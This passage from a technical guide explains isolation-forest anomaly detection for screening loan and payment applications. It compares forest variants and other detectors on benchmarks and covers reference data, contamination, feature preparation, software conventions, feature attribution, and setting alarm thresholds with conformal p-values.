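| SpamBase | around several minor groups | 0.636 | 0.452 | 0.732 |
| Annthyroid | around several minor groups | 0.830 | 0.772 | 0.871 |
| Mnist | one rare class | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| ForestCover | one rare class | 0.851 | 0.704 | 0.546 |

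The Fair-Cut Forest did better than the plain forest where the anomalies gather around several minor groups, which Cortes considers the more interesting case, and much worse on ForestCover. It also had twice as many trees and no depth limit. Giving the plain forest the same settings raised its AUROC on SpamBase to 0.693, which accounts for more than half of the Fair-Cut Forest's improvement on that dataset.

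The evidence for SCiForest is weaker. Cortes could not reproduce its published results until he removed its depth limit. Its AUROC on Annthyroid then rose to 0.967, but on SpamBase it still did worse than random guessing.

### Values beyond the range of the reference data

A forest fitted on the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives both 4 and 100 a score of 0.56, because no cut falls outside the range of the reference data. Both scores are below the lender's threshold of 0.60, so neither value would be flagged.

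SCiForest partly fixes this. It extends each group's range by its own width in each direction, and a cut doesn't count towards the path of an input outside the extended range. A range of 1 to 4 becomes −2 to 7. For an input of 100, no cut counts, so the path length is zero and the score is 1. With five features, though, this rule removes only the cuts on the feature with the extreme value, and the other four can still produce a long path.

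When Cortes added this penalty to the plain forest, the average AUROC rose only from 0.7908 to 0.7912. But he scored the same data he had used to fit the forests, so no input fell far outside the whole reference range. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a screen that has to handle new inputs.

In Szalai and Horváth's RIFT, the score does depend on how far away a new input is. RIFT joins the reference points with the shortest possible network of links and adds up how large each link appears from the input. A low total marks the input as unusual, as a short path does in an isolation forest. For the same four reference values, the total is 1.62 for a new value of 7 and 1.03 for 100. Because the total never falls below 1, it is only slightly lower for 1,000 than for 100.

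A separate range check is simpler than any of these. The lender can set a minimum and maximum for each feature and hold any application with a value outside them before the forest scores it. This would catch an income typed with extra digits, for instance. The limits should come from what the lender knows about its loans and customers rather than from the reference data, which may already contain such errors.

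### Unusual combinations and irrelevant features

Some anomalies are unusual only in how they combine common values. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) gives the example of a white elephant in a table of all the world's animals. The table has many elephants and many white animals, so the white elephant stands out only when colour and species are considered together. For a lender, the equivalent might be a large loan over a very short term, if large loans and short terms are each common.

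A tree can separate such an input quickly only if it cuts on both of the relevant features, and it chooses features at random. Suppose a path has eight cuts, each equally likely to fall on any feature. The chance that it cuts on both relevant features is about 68% with five features, 10% with 20, and 1.6% with 56. Irrelevant features therefore make these inputs harder to separate, even if they contain only noise.

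Gopalan and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant features by adding 50 columns of random numbers to two datasets with six features each. The forest's performance dropped by 15% on one and 20% on the other. In a synthetic test with two informative features, the forest was effectively choosing at random once they added six noisy features.

The PIDForest detector looks for sparse regions. The sparsity of a region is its volume divided by the number of points inside it. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the stretch from 5 to 10 covers 5/9 of the range and holds one point, so its sparsity is 0.56. The stretch from 1 to 5 covers 4/9 and holds four points, so its sparsity is 0.11. At each step, PIDForest tries every feature and picks the cuts that make sparsity vary most between the resulting regions, so it seldom cuts on features that contain only noise. An input's score in each tree is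 the sparsity of its leaf, and its final score is the 75th percentile of its scores across all the trees.

With the 50 noisy columns, PIDForest lost 2% on the first dataset and 13% on the second, so it reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The plain forest had treated anomalies between two clusters as normal, but PIDForest recognised them. In another test, Gopalan and colleagues hid 30 identical anomalies among 970 other points. PIDForest found them at every sample size they tried, while the plain forest found them only with small samples.

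On 12 real datasets, PIDForest had the best or joint best AUROC on six and the plain forest on three. PIDForest's inventors ran this comparison themselves, and the differences were often small. On the mammography data without added noise, the plain forest scored 0.862 and PIDForest 0.840. A lender with many doubtful features has a good reason to try PIDForest, but it would be easier to start by removing the features that nobody can justify.

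### False low scores from straight cuts

The plain forest cuts on one feature at a time, so on a plot of two features every cut is horizontal or vertical. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, showed that this distorts the scores. They fitted a forest on a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0), where the score should depend only on the distance from the centre, but the map of scores had bands of low values running out from the cloud along both axes. The cuts that divide the cloud also run through the empty space to either side of it, above it and below it. As a result, a point near (4, 0) passes many more cuts than one near (3, 3), although both are clearly outside the cloud.

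Two clusters make the problem worse. With data around (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the forest gives low scores in both places even though neither contains any data. Hariri and colleagues call these "ghost" clusters. A new input at (10, 10) is unusual because it combines the first value of one cluster with the second value of the other. Once a cut has separated the two clusters, the input stays with one of them, and later cuts fall only within that cluster's range, so they cannot show that the input lies far outside it.

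Hariri and colleagues tried two repairs. The first rotates each tree's sample by a random angle, so that the bands point in different directions and average out. They preferred the second, the Extended Isolation Forest, which gives every cut a random slope. It removed the bands and ghosts from their maps and gave points of equal density much more similar scores.

Independent evidence on real data is fairly good. Of the forest variants Cortes tested, he judged this the only one that was consistently better than the plain forest or not much worse. With the original software, the AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.905 on ForestCover but fell from 0.830 to 0.741 on Annthyroid. Hariri and colleagues reported no appreciable difference in computation time, but in Cortes's test on ForestCover their software took 75 times as long as the plain forest. His own version took about twice as long as the plain forest,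 so the slowness came mostly from how the original software was programmed.

*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes another version, which lets users set how sensitive the forest is in each direction. On two-dimensional test data, the average scores followed the settings. This could suit a lender that cares more about an odd ratio of loan to income than about either amount, but the lender would have to know in advance that the ratio matters more.

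Sloping cuts are still straight, and a few straight cuts can't separate the hole in a ring from the ring. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) addresses this by passing the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights and then growing ordinary trees on the outputs. A straight cut on the outputs corresponds to a curved cut in the original data. However, the cuts no longer refer to income or months at an address, so a lender's reviewer will find it harder to see why the screen flagged an application.

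RIFT makes no cuts, and its score maps have no bands. But it measures distances, so the user has to put all the features on comparable scales first. With the same number of trees and points per tree, it ran two to four times slower than the forest on datasets with few features and 10 to 30 times slower on those with many.

### Rankings on broad benchmarks

The standard benchmark for detectors on tables of data is ADBench, which researchers published in 2022. Its main finding was that no detector consistently beats the rest. Szalai and Horváth ran the forest and other detectors on its 47 classic datasets with default settings. They left the slower methods out of the 13 largest, so the fullest comparison covers the other 34. These are the average AUROCs on those 34 datasets:

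| Detector | How it scores an input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.756 |
| RIFT (exact version) | Apparent size of the links between points | 0.753 |
| k-NN | Distance to its nearest neighbours | 0.748 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.734 |
| HBOS | How rare each value is, one feature at a time | 0.730 |
| ECOD | How extreme each value is, one feature at a time | 0.721 |
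| LOF | Local density compared with its neighbours' | 0.648 |

Although it dates from 2008, the isolation forest narrowly came first in a comparison by RIFT's inventors, who had no obvious reason to favour it. Only the faster methods ran on all 47 datasets, and across these the forest and the sampled version of RIFT tied at 0.763.

The averages combine datasets with very different results. On the letter dataset, k-NN reached 0.901 and the forest 0.636, but the forest did better on cardio, a set of heart recordings, with 0.931 to k-NN's 0.692. On several datasets, including Wilt and yeast, the forest did worse than guessing.

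Szalai and Horváth did not include pretrained tabular detectors in their ranking. These are neural networks trained on many tables and then applied to a new one. A lender therefore can't use the ranking to judge whether such a model would outperform the forest.

### When to choose another detector

If the anomalies are extreme values in a single known feature, a limit on that feature is easier to explain than a forest and may work better. Most of the anomalies in the Annthyroid dataset stand out in one very skewed column. When Cortes made the forest favour columns with heavy tails, its AUROC on Annthyroid rose from 0.827 to 0.979, but its results on the other two datasets in that test got slightly worse.

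HBOS and ECOD extend this idea to many features by examining each one separately. They are fast and give the same scores every time, but they can't detect unusual combinations of feature values. On a synthetic dataset with two elongated clusters at right angles, Szalai and Horváth found AUROCs of 0.324 for HBOS and 0.526 for ECOD, compared with 0.995 for the isolation forest.

k-NN is a good choice for a modest amount of reference data when the likely anomalies are isolated points in gaps. The forest's speed advantage matters less at that size. On the dataset with 19,020 rows, k-NN took 0.17 seconds and the forest 0.19. The user has to scale the features, because otherwise a difference of £1,000 in income would outweigh any difference in the term of the loan. Known clusters of fraud also have to come out of the reference data, or k-NN will treat the next member as ordinary.

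A detector that makes a strong assumption about the shape of the data can outperform all of these when the assumption holds. In Cortes's comparison, a linear one-class SVM scored 0.982 on ForestCover and the plain forest scored 0.851, although the SVM took about an hour and the forest took a fraction of a second. On SpamBase, the same SVM scored 0.235, far worse than guessing. A lender should consider such a detector only if it has enough labelled anomalies to test how well the detector works on its own data.

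## Fitting the forest: reference data, settings and checks

To fit an isolation forest, the lender has to choose which past applications to use, turn them into numbers and pick a few settings. Before relying on the forest, the lender should look at which applications score highest and why.

### Choosing the reference data

The right period for the reference data depends on what the lender wants to detect. The lender should fit the forest on the loan model's training data to find applicants unlike those in it. To find unusual traffic, it should use recent applications from a period long enough to include month-ends, Christmas and other regular busy times. Coverage matters more than size, since 100 trees with 256 applications each draw only 25,600 in total.

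The data should also include every group of customers that the screen will score. Even then, a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants will be absent from about 77% of the trees, so its members may score high. *Package ‘isotree’* (Cortes, 2024), the manual for his isolation forest library, describes row weights that could help. A higher weight can make a row more likely to enter each tree's sample, or make it count as several identical rows. Either way, all the group's members, including any fraudsters, will look more ordinary.

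Duplicates matter because no cut can separate identical applications. If 30 of the 256 applications in a tree are copies of one another, the software adds c(30), about six cuts, to the path length of any input that lands with them. A strange application can then look ordinary just because a faulty form kept resubmitting it. The lender should remove copies caused by retries or double logging, but keep identical applications from different people, since they are evidence of what is common.

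Duplicate rows can also spoil a test of the forest. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, found that the official software for the ADBench benchmark duplicated the rows of twelve small datasets before splitting them, so most test rows had a copy in the reference data. With 200,000 reference applications, a given copy would appear in only about one tree in 800, but with 500 it would appear in about half of the trees.

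A lender that offers both student and business loans has to decide whether to fit one forest or two. A request for £50,000 may be ordinary for a business but very rare for a student. In a shared forest, a tree has to split on both the amount and the type of loan to isolate the student's request quickly. Separate forests avoid this, but each needs its own data and threshold. A separate forest makes little sense for a type of loan with only 300 past applications, because each tree's sample would include most of them and would no longer break up clusters of fraud.

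### Accidental contamination

Undiscovered frauds in the reference data make similar frauds look ordinary. Suppose each tree is built from 256 applications and takes five cuts on average to separate a gang's nearly identical applications from everyone else's. The table gives a rough estimate of how the gang's share of the reference data affects the score of its next application.

| Gang's share | Gang applications per tree | Extra cuts | Average path | Score |
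|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 25.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 0.49 |

At 1% contamination, the application still scores above the lender's threshold of 0.60, but at 10% it looks ordinary. This is close to the worst case, because all the contamination comes from one tight cluster, and scattered frauds would hide one another much less.

*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* varied the share of anomalies in the fitting data from 0% to 10% and tested each detector on the original datasets. The detectors generally performed worse as the share rose.

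Bershtman and Cohen measured the cost on ADBench's 47 classic datasets. They fitted each detector once on ordinary points only and once on data that kept the dataset's own share of anomalies, so their results don't correspond to a single contamination rate. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Clean reference data | Contaminated reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
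| k-NN | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| LOF | 0.829 | 0.654 |

The forest's score fell far less than those of the two neighbour-based detectors, but it started lower. Its narrow lead over k-NN in Szalai and Horváth's ranking therefore shouldn't reassure a lender with clean data. Bershtman and Cohen's own detector, FOCUS, measures distances between embeddings from a pretrained neural network for tables. It beat the forest in both settings, scoring 0.859 and 0.800, but it needs a graphics processor and handled about 3,500 inputs a minute.

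Entry errors cause a different problem, because one extreme value can hide a less extreme outlier. Suppose the incomes in a tree's sample run up to £400,000, except for one mistyped as £31 million, and a new applicant claims £5 million. About 84% of the time, the first cut on income falls between £5 million and £31 million and leaves the new applicant with the ordinary ones. Later cuts on income fall within the ordinary range and can't separate the applicant from the highest earners. One such error in 200,000 applications hardly matters, but if 1% of incomes are mistyped this way, 92% of the trees are affected. Cortes found that SCiForest's deliberately placed cuts seemed less sensitive to a stray point than random ones. Setting range limits on the reference data is a simpler remedy.

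The lender should remove confirmed frauds and obvious errors, but it shouldn't delete records just because a first forest scores them highly. That would also remove honest people in rare circumstances, and the next forest would score similar people even higher. Bershtman and Cohen instead gave less weight to reference points that lay far from their neighbours. This raised their detector's AUROC by only 0.001 when they set the share of anomalies in the reference data to 2%, and by 0.020 at 20%. Heavy cleaning may not be worth the effort when contamination is low.

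*Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) calls an accurate estimate of the contamination ratio crucial for detectors such as the isolation forest. But in scikit-learn's source code (*sklearn/ensemble/_iforest.py*), the "contamination" setting changes only the threshold, after the software has grown the trees, so it doesn't remove anomalies from the training data.

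### Preparing the features

Linearly rescaling a feature, such as converting incomes from pounds to thousands of pounds, has no effect on the forest. Every gap between values keeps the same share of the range, so it has the same chance of being cut.

Taking logarithms does change the gaps. Suppose five incomes are £1,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. In pounds, the first cut isolates the highest income 80% of the time and the lowest 10% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, it isolates the highest 30% of the time and the lowest 57% of the time. The lender should therefore use logarithms if it thinks of incomes in ratios, so that £1,000 is much stranger than £200,000.

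Transforming features can greatly affect detection. In *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique*, Agrahari Baniya, Aryal and KC (2021) transformed every feature in eight datasets and ran scikit-learn's forest on the results. Taking logarithms lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.626 on Breastw, a breast cancer dataset, and raised it from 0.659 to 0.757 on Satellite. Their transformation was unusually severe because they first scaled each feature to a range from 0 to 1 and added a tiny constant, so the lowest 1% of the original range took up half of the logarithmic scale. Taking the logarithm of income directly would usually distort the data less.

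They recommend replacing each value with its average rank across many small samples, because ranks don't depend on units or scale. With the isolation forest, though, this beat the untransformed data on only two of the eight datasets. Without labelled anomalies to test on, the lender should transform a feature only if it has a business reason to do so.

According to scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* reference page, the software converts inputs to 32-bit numbers, so very large values can lose detail. A timestamp in seconds since 1970 is now around 1.8 billion. 32-bit numbers of that size are 128 apart, so two applications sent a minute apart can end up with the same time. Using the number of seconds since the device's last application avoids this problem.

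Categories need more thought. If the lender codes the purpose of a loan as 1 for a car, 2 for a home and 3 for a wedding, the numbers impose an order in which homes lie between cars and weddings. Giving each purpose its own yes-or-no column removes the order, but twelve purposes then need twelve columns. With four other features, three quarters of the columns describe the purpose, so most early cuts will fall on them.

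Cortes's isotree accepts categories directly. By default, a cut on a category sends one purpose to one side and the rest to the other. A new purpose goes with the rest, so being new does not shorten its path. A separate rule that holds inputs with unknown categories is safer.

Missing values can also make an application look more ordinary than it is. When a cut uses a missing feature, isotree by default follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how much of the fitting data went each way. It therefore treats an applicant who leaves out their income roughly like an average applicant on that feature. If leaving out income is suspicious, the lender should add a yes-or-no feature for whether the applicant gave one. Current scikit-learn code also accepts missing values, although older programs may fill them in first.

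An isolation forest cannot split on a feature that has the same value throughout the reference data. If every past application was in pounds, the currency feature will not shorten the path of an application in dollars. Features that are nearly always zero have a similar problem. If only 0.1% of applications have another value, about 77% of the trees are built from samples in which the feature is always zero. Fixed rules work better for both kinds of feature.

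### Number of trees, sample size and seed

The bound from Zheng and colleagues is too loose to set the number of trees, because it allows path lengths anywhere from zero to the number of points in the tree, while real path lengths usually differ by only a few cuts. Their experiments with 100 to 1,000 trees are a better guide, but the experiments cover only single features.

With more features, the standard error of an application's average path length gives a rough idea of how much its score will vary by chance. If the path length has a standard deviation of two cuts from tree to tree, the average over 100 trees has a standard error of 0.2 cuts, which changes a score of 0.60 by about 0.008. With 1,000 trees, the change is about 0.003. The lender can calculate the actual standard deviation from its own trees.

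Small errors in the scores matter most at the very top of a long ranked list. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, used a forest to search for unusual objects among about 67 million records from a sky survey. They fitted it three times with the default 100 trees and 256 points, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Experts then checked the 100 highest-scored objects from each run and found 11, 48 and 22 artefacts, such as the tracks of planes and satellites.

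The lists with 11 and 48 artefacts could have had at most 63 objects in common, so at least 37 of the top 100 changed with the seed. This is an extreme test, because the top 100 was a tiny fraction of the data. A lender that reviews the top 1% should see less variation, but it can check:

1. Fit ten forests with the same data and settings but different seeds.
2. Use each forest to score the same 20,000 recent applications.
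3. List the 200 highest-scored applications for each forest, and count how many each pair of lists has in common.
4. If the average overlap is below about 90%, double the number of trees and repeat.

Two unrelated lists would share only about two applications. If the overlap stays low with many trees, the scores around the 200th place may be almost tied, and then the exact order hardly matters. The lender should also count how many applications cross its threshold when the seed changes, since those applicants get a different decision by chance. Using more trees takes little computation, since scoring an application with 1,000 trees takes at most 8,000 comparisons.

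Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. scikit-learn leaves the seed unset by default, so two fits on the same data give slightly different scores. isotree defaults to seed 1, so the variation stays hidden until somebody changes the seed. In some software that grows trees in parallel, the result can also depend on the number of threads. coniferest's *Exploring Isolation Forest* explains that this library avoids the problem by drawing the seeds for all trees in advance.

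The default sample size of 256 is a reasonable start. A larger sample includes more members of small, honest groups. With 4,096 applications per tree, a group that makes up 0.1% of applications is absent from fewer than 2% of the trees. But a larger sample also includes more members of any gang, and their similar applications make one another harder to isolate. The lender can try 64, 256 and 1,024 and compare how highly each forest scores known frauds, after removing those frauds from the reference data. Cortes suggests that if the average score is far below 0.5, the forest may need more trees or larger samples, or the data may be too skewed for random cuts.

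The depth limit seldom needs changing. scikit-learn sets it from the sample size and doesn't let users set it separately. isotree does, but Cortes recommends deeper trees mainly when cuts are placed deliberately or when the forest is used for something other than finding anomalies.

### Software conventions

scikit-learn reverses the sign of the original score, so its lowest numbers belong to the most unusual inputs. These are its outputs for the lender's two applications with the default settings:

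| Output | Ordinary application | Busy device |
|---|---|---|
| Original anomaly score | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| `score_samples` | −0.43 | −0.68 |
| `decision_function` | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| `predict` | 1 | −1 |

`decision_function` subtracts an offset, −0.5 by default, from the output of `score_samples`. With this default, an input whose original score is above 0.5 gets a negative result and the label −1.

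These conventions make several mistakes easy. If reviewers sort `score_samples` from highest to lowest, they start with the most ordinary applications. If a programmer flags every output above 0.60, the screen flags nothing, because all the outputs are negative. The correct test is whether `score_samples` is below −0.60. The labels from `predict` use 0.5 instead, so an application with a score of 0.55 gets a −1 even though it is below the lender's cutoff of 0.60. Python also treats both 1 and −1 as true, so a program that checks only whether the label is "true" flags every application.

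Older code can behave differently. Debian's *iforest.py*, a copy of an earlier scikit-learn version, has an option called `behaviour`, which changes the zero point of `decision_function`. Until version 0.22, scikit-learn also set contamination to 0.1 by default, which set the threshold to flag about 10% of the reference data. ikpykit's *IForest*, a wrapper around scikit-learn's forest, still has this default. The lender should record the version and every setting with the saved forest, and check after each upgrade that a few known applications still get the same scores.

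isotree keeps 0.5 as the natural threshold for scores based on path length, but its defaults are 500 trees and up to 10,000 rows per tree. With samples of 10,000, a score of 0.60 corresponds to an average path of about 13 cuts instead of 7.6, so a threshold from scikit-learn doesn't carry over. The larger samples also weaken the protection against masking, since a gang with 0.15% of the reference data would have about 15 applications in each tree.

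Cortes thinks isotree's defaults are more likely to produce good models, but he recommends smaller samples and fewer trees for large datasets. He advises users who want to imitate scikit-learn to use 100 trees, 256 rows per tree, cuts on one feature and one processor thread, and to turn off the handling of missing values. isotree can also score by density, with a natural threshold of 0, so a program that switches scoring methods must also change its threshold.

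The same path can produce slightly different scores depending on how c is calculated. For c(2), scikit-learn uses the exact value of 1, but for larger leaves it uses a logarithmic approximation. For a leaf with three points, this adds 1.21 cuts to the path length, while the exact formula adds 1.67.

### Checking which features isolated an input

Before using the screen, the lender's staff should read the 100 highest-scored reference applications and a random sample of the others. They can sort the high-scored ones into data errors, frauds, honest but rare cases and cases they can't explain. If the list is full of data errors, the lender should repair its records and refit the forest.

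Staff also need to know which features produced each high score. Path-based attribution follows an application through every tree and credits the features that separated it from the rest. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. Kartha and colleagues' version gives features more weight when the path is short. ExIFFI gives more credit to a cut that leaves the application on the smaller side of an uneven split.

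In a simplified example, a cut on the loan term leaves the busy device's application in a group of 130 out of 256, and a cut on the device count then isolates it. Suppose the feature used in each cut is credited with log₂(group size before the cut / group size after it). The loan term then gets 1.0 and the device count gets 7.0. Averaging over all the trees reduces the credit that irrelevant features receive by chance.

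The result is a list of feature weights. Ceschin and colleagues point out that such lists don't show which values or ranges separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones. The lists can also mislead when an application is odd only in its combination of values, because the weight is spread over features that each look normal. Staff can supplement the list by changing one feature to a typical value and scoring the application again. If reducing the device count from fourteen to one lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.45, the count was the main reason for the flag. This test fails when either of two odd features alone would keep the score high, so staff may need to change features in pairs.

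A decision predicate graph describes the whole forest instead of one application. Ceschin and colleagues first use the forest to label each reference input as an outlier or an inlier. They then record the conditions that each input meets in each tree, such as "device count above 7", and discard the outliers' paths that exceed the depth limit. They remove the cut values, because random values seldom recur from tree to tree, and keep only the feature and direction, so "device count above 7" becomes "device count, above". Each remaining condition is a node, and a link between two nodes shows how often one condition directly follows the other.

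Outliers are rare, so their paths need extra weight in the graph. If the forest labels 2,000 of 200,000 applications as outliers, each step on an outlier's path counts 100 times and each step on an inlier's path about once. The Inlier-Outlier Propagation Score then shows whether a condition tends to lead towards outliers or inliers. With five features there are at most ten conditions, so the lender can easily see whether an irrelevant feature, such as an application's serial number, causes many of the flags.

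The graph doesn't show the value at which a device count becomes unusual, because the method has removed the cut values. It also depends on the forest's own labels, so it explains mistaken flags as readily as correct ones, and staff still have to compare the flags with what they know about the applicants. If recent immigrants fill the top of the list because their short credit files isolate them, the lender should reconsider the file-length feature or this group's share of the reference data before the screen delays any real applications.

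## Setting the alarm threshold

An isolation forest ranks inputs by score, but somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a flag. In most uses, nearly all inputs are ordinary, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a payment company screens one million requests a day, and 0.1% of them are anomalies. Its screen flags 80% of the 1,000 anomalies and 1% of the 999,000 ordinary requests. That makes 800 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so only 7.4% of the flags are correct.

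With π for the share of anomalies, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Detection rate of 40% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
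| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 88.9% |
| Anomalies are 1% of requests | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| Anomalies are 0.01% of requests | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Catching every anomaly would barely improve precision, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it sixfold. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. But raising the threshold lowers the detection rate as well as the false alarm rate, so the company would also lose some of its 800 correct flags.

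If each review takes five minutes, 10,790 flags take about 900 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 110 people. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that frequent false alarms also tire reviewers and erode trust in the system. If the screen holds every flagged request, nearly 10,000 ordinary customers have to wait.

Reviewing flagged requests can be worth the cost even at a precision of 7.4%. Suppose a review costs £5 and an undetected anomaly costs £2,000. The company then spends about £54,000 a day on reviews and prevents £1.6 million in losses. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 82% and the false alarm rate to 2%, the company would review another 10,010 requests a day, at a cost of £50,050, to catch 20 more anomalies worth £40,000. The extra reviews would lose £10,050 a day, but a comparison of total benefit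 with total cost would not reveal this, because the total benefit would still be far larger.

The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Logging a request uses almost no resources, so the company could log every request that scores above a low threshold and hold only those that score above a much higher one.

### Fixed scores and the contamination setting

The simplest rule is to flag every input that scores above a fixed threshold, such as the lender's 0.60. The false alarm rate at that threshold depends on the shape of the data, the choice of features and the size of each tree's sample, so it can't be worked out from the score formula alone. In the earlier example with the evenly spaced values 1 to 5, the two end values score 0.57. A threshold of 0.5 would flag them, which is 40% of a dataset that contains no anomalies.

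The contamination setting in scikit-learn fixes the share of the reference data to flag. This controls the workload better than a fixed score does, but it doesn't control the share of flags that are wrong. At a setting of 1%, the payment company would get roughly 10,000 flags a day. With only 1,000 anomalies, at most 10% of those flags could be correct, even if the forest ranked every request perfectly. The setting would also flag 1% of a dataset with no anomalies.

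A smaller problem is that the threshold comes from the scores of the same inputs that the software used to grow the trees. In the earlier examples, 10 scores 0.69 in a tree that contains it, but only 0.56 as a new input to a tree grown on 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 200,000 reference applications, this hardly affects the threshold because each application is in very few trees, but with 500 it could.

### Held-out scores and conformal p-values

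It is better to set the threshold using ordinary inputs that were not used to fit the forest. The lender sets aside some past applications as a calibration set, fits the forest on the rest, and scores the calibration set. If it wants a false alarm rate of 1%, it sets the threshold so that about 1% of the calibration scores lie above it. Holding data back does the forest little harm, since its trees use only a small part of a large dataset.

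A conformal p-value makes this rule exact. For a new input and a calibration set of n inputs,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the lender has 999 calibration applications and four score 0.68 or more. The application from the busy device, which scored 0.68, has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If 612 calibration applications score at least 0.43, the application from the woman who wants £8,000, which scored 0.43, has a p-value of 0.613. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 1%, the lender flags every application with a p-value of 0.01 or less. With 999 calibration scores, these are the applications that score above the tenth-highest calibration score.

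This works because nothing distinguishes an ordinary new application from the 999 calibration applications. When its score is ranked with theirs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Its p-value is 0.01 or less only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance. Ties can only make the p-value larger, because the formula counts a tied calibration score as if it were higher. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 1%.

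Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value matters most when the calibration set is small. If a lender has 100 calibration inputs, an ordinary application has a 2 in 101 chance of ranking first or second by anomaly score. A lender aiming for a 1% false alarm rate would therefore get almost 2% if it flagged every application that at most one calibration input matches or beats, reasoning that one in 100 is 1%. With the added ones, an application in second place has a p-value of 2/101, which is above 1%, so the lender flags only an application in first place.

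The argument holds however the forest calculates its scores. It would hold even for a detector that gave out random numbers, although that detector would catch anomalies no more often than it flagged ordinary inputs. The calibration inputs and the new ordinary input must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that this is a weaker condition than being independent draws from one distribution. For example, applications drawn at random from a fixed pile without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

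Several ordinary practices break the assumption:

- The lender calibrates on applications from June and screens the ones that arrive before Christmas.
- Staff pick "typical" applications for the calibration set, so new applicants look stranger than they should.
- The lender refits the forest but keeps the old calibration scores. Even a change of random seed alters the scores, so the lender has to score the calibration set again.

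Weighted p-values can correct for some changes in traffic, but only if the lender can estimate how the traffic has changed.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% target is an average over all ordinary applicants. If 2% of applicants are recent immigrants and the screen flags 20% of them, the overall rate is still about 1% as long as it flags only 0.6% of everyone else. Using a separate calibration set for each group would bound each group's rate, but this requires enough past applications from every group.

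A p-value of 0.005 also doesn't mean that the application has a 0.5% chance of being ordinary. At a false alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the payment company's flagged requests were ordinary, even though every flagged request would have had a p-value of 0.01 or less.

### Unlucky calibration sets

The 1% bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that the lender might have drawn. The lender has only one, and if it contains unusually few high scores, the actual false alarm rate can exceed 1%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of this rate across calibration sets. With n calibration inputs, a target of α and no tied scores, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

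For 999 calibration applications and a target of 1%, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Roughly 7% of calibration sets would give a rate above 1.5%. With 9,999 calibration applications, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 percentage points. The spread relative to the target shrinks with the square root of nα, so a lender that cuts its target from 1% to 0.1% needs ten times as many calibration applications to keep the same relative spread.

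A lender that wants more certainty can flag only applications that score above the sixth-highest of 999 calibration scores, instead of the tenth-highest. By the same distribution, this stricter threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

That calculation works for one target chosen in advance. If the lender wants to look at the scores before choosing, it needs a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues provide several such bounds, which give larger p-values with a guarantee that holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one of their corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A cruder standard bound would add about 0.04 to every p-value, so the screen could never flag anything at a 1% target.

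Bates and colleagues applied their bounds to an isolation forest on simulated data with 1,000 calibration points. They found with 90% confidence that flagging scores above 0.5, on the original scale, would give a false alarm rate below 2.5%. The bound applies only to that forest and that data, since the same threshold flagged two of the five evenly spaced values.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

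Limiting the false alarm rate to 1% doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, as the payment company's figures show. When inputs arrive in a batch, such as a day's logged requests, a screen can control that share more directly by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. A batch with no flags counts as zero.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, aims for a chosen false discovery rate α across a batch of m inputs:

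1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second with 2α/m, the third with 3α/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit.
4. Flag that input and every input with a smaller p-value.

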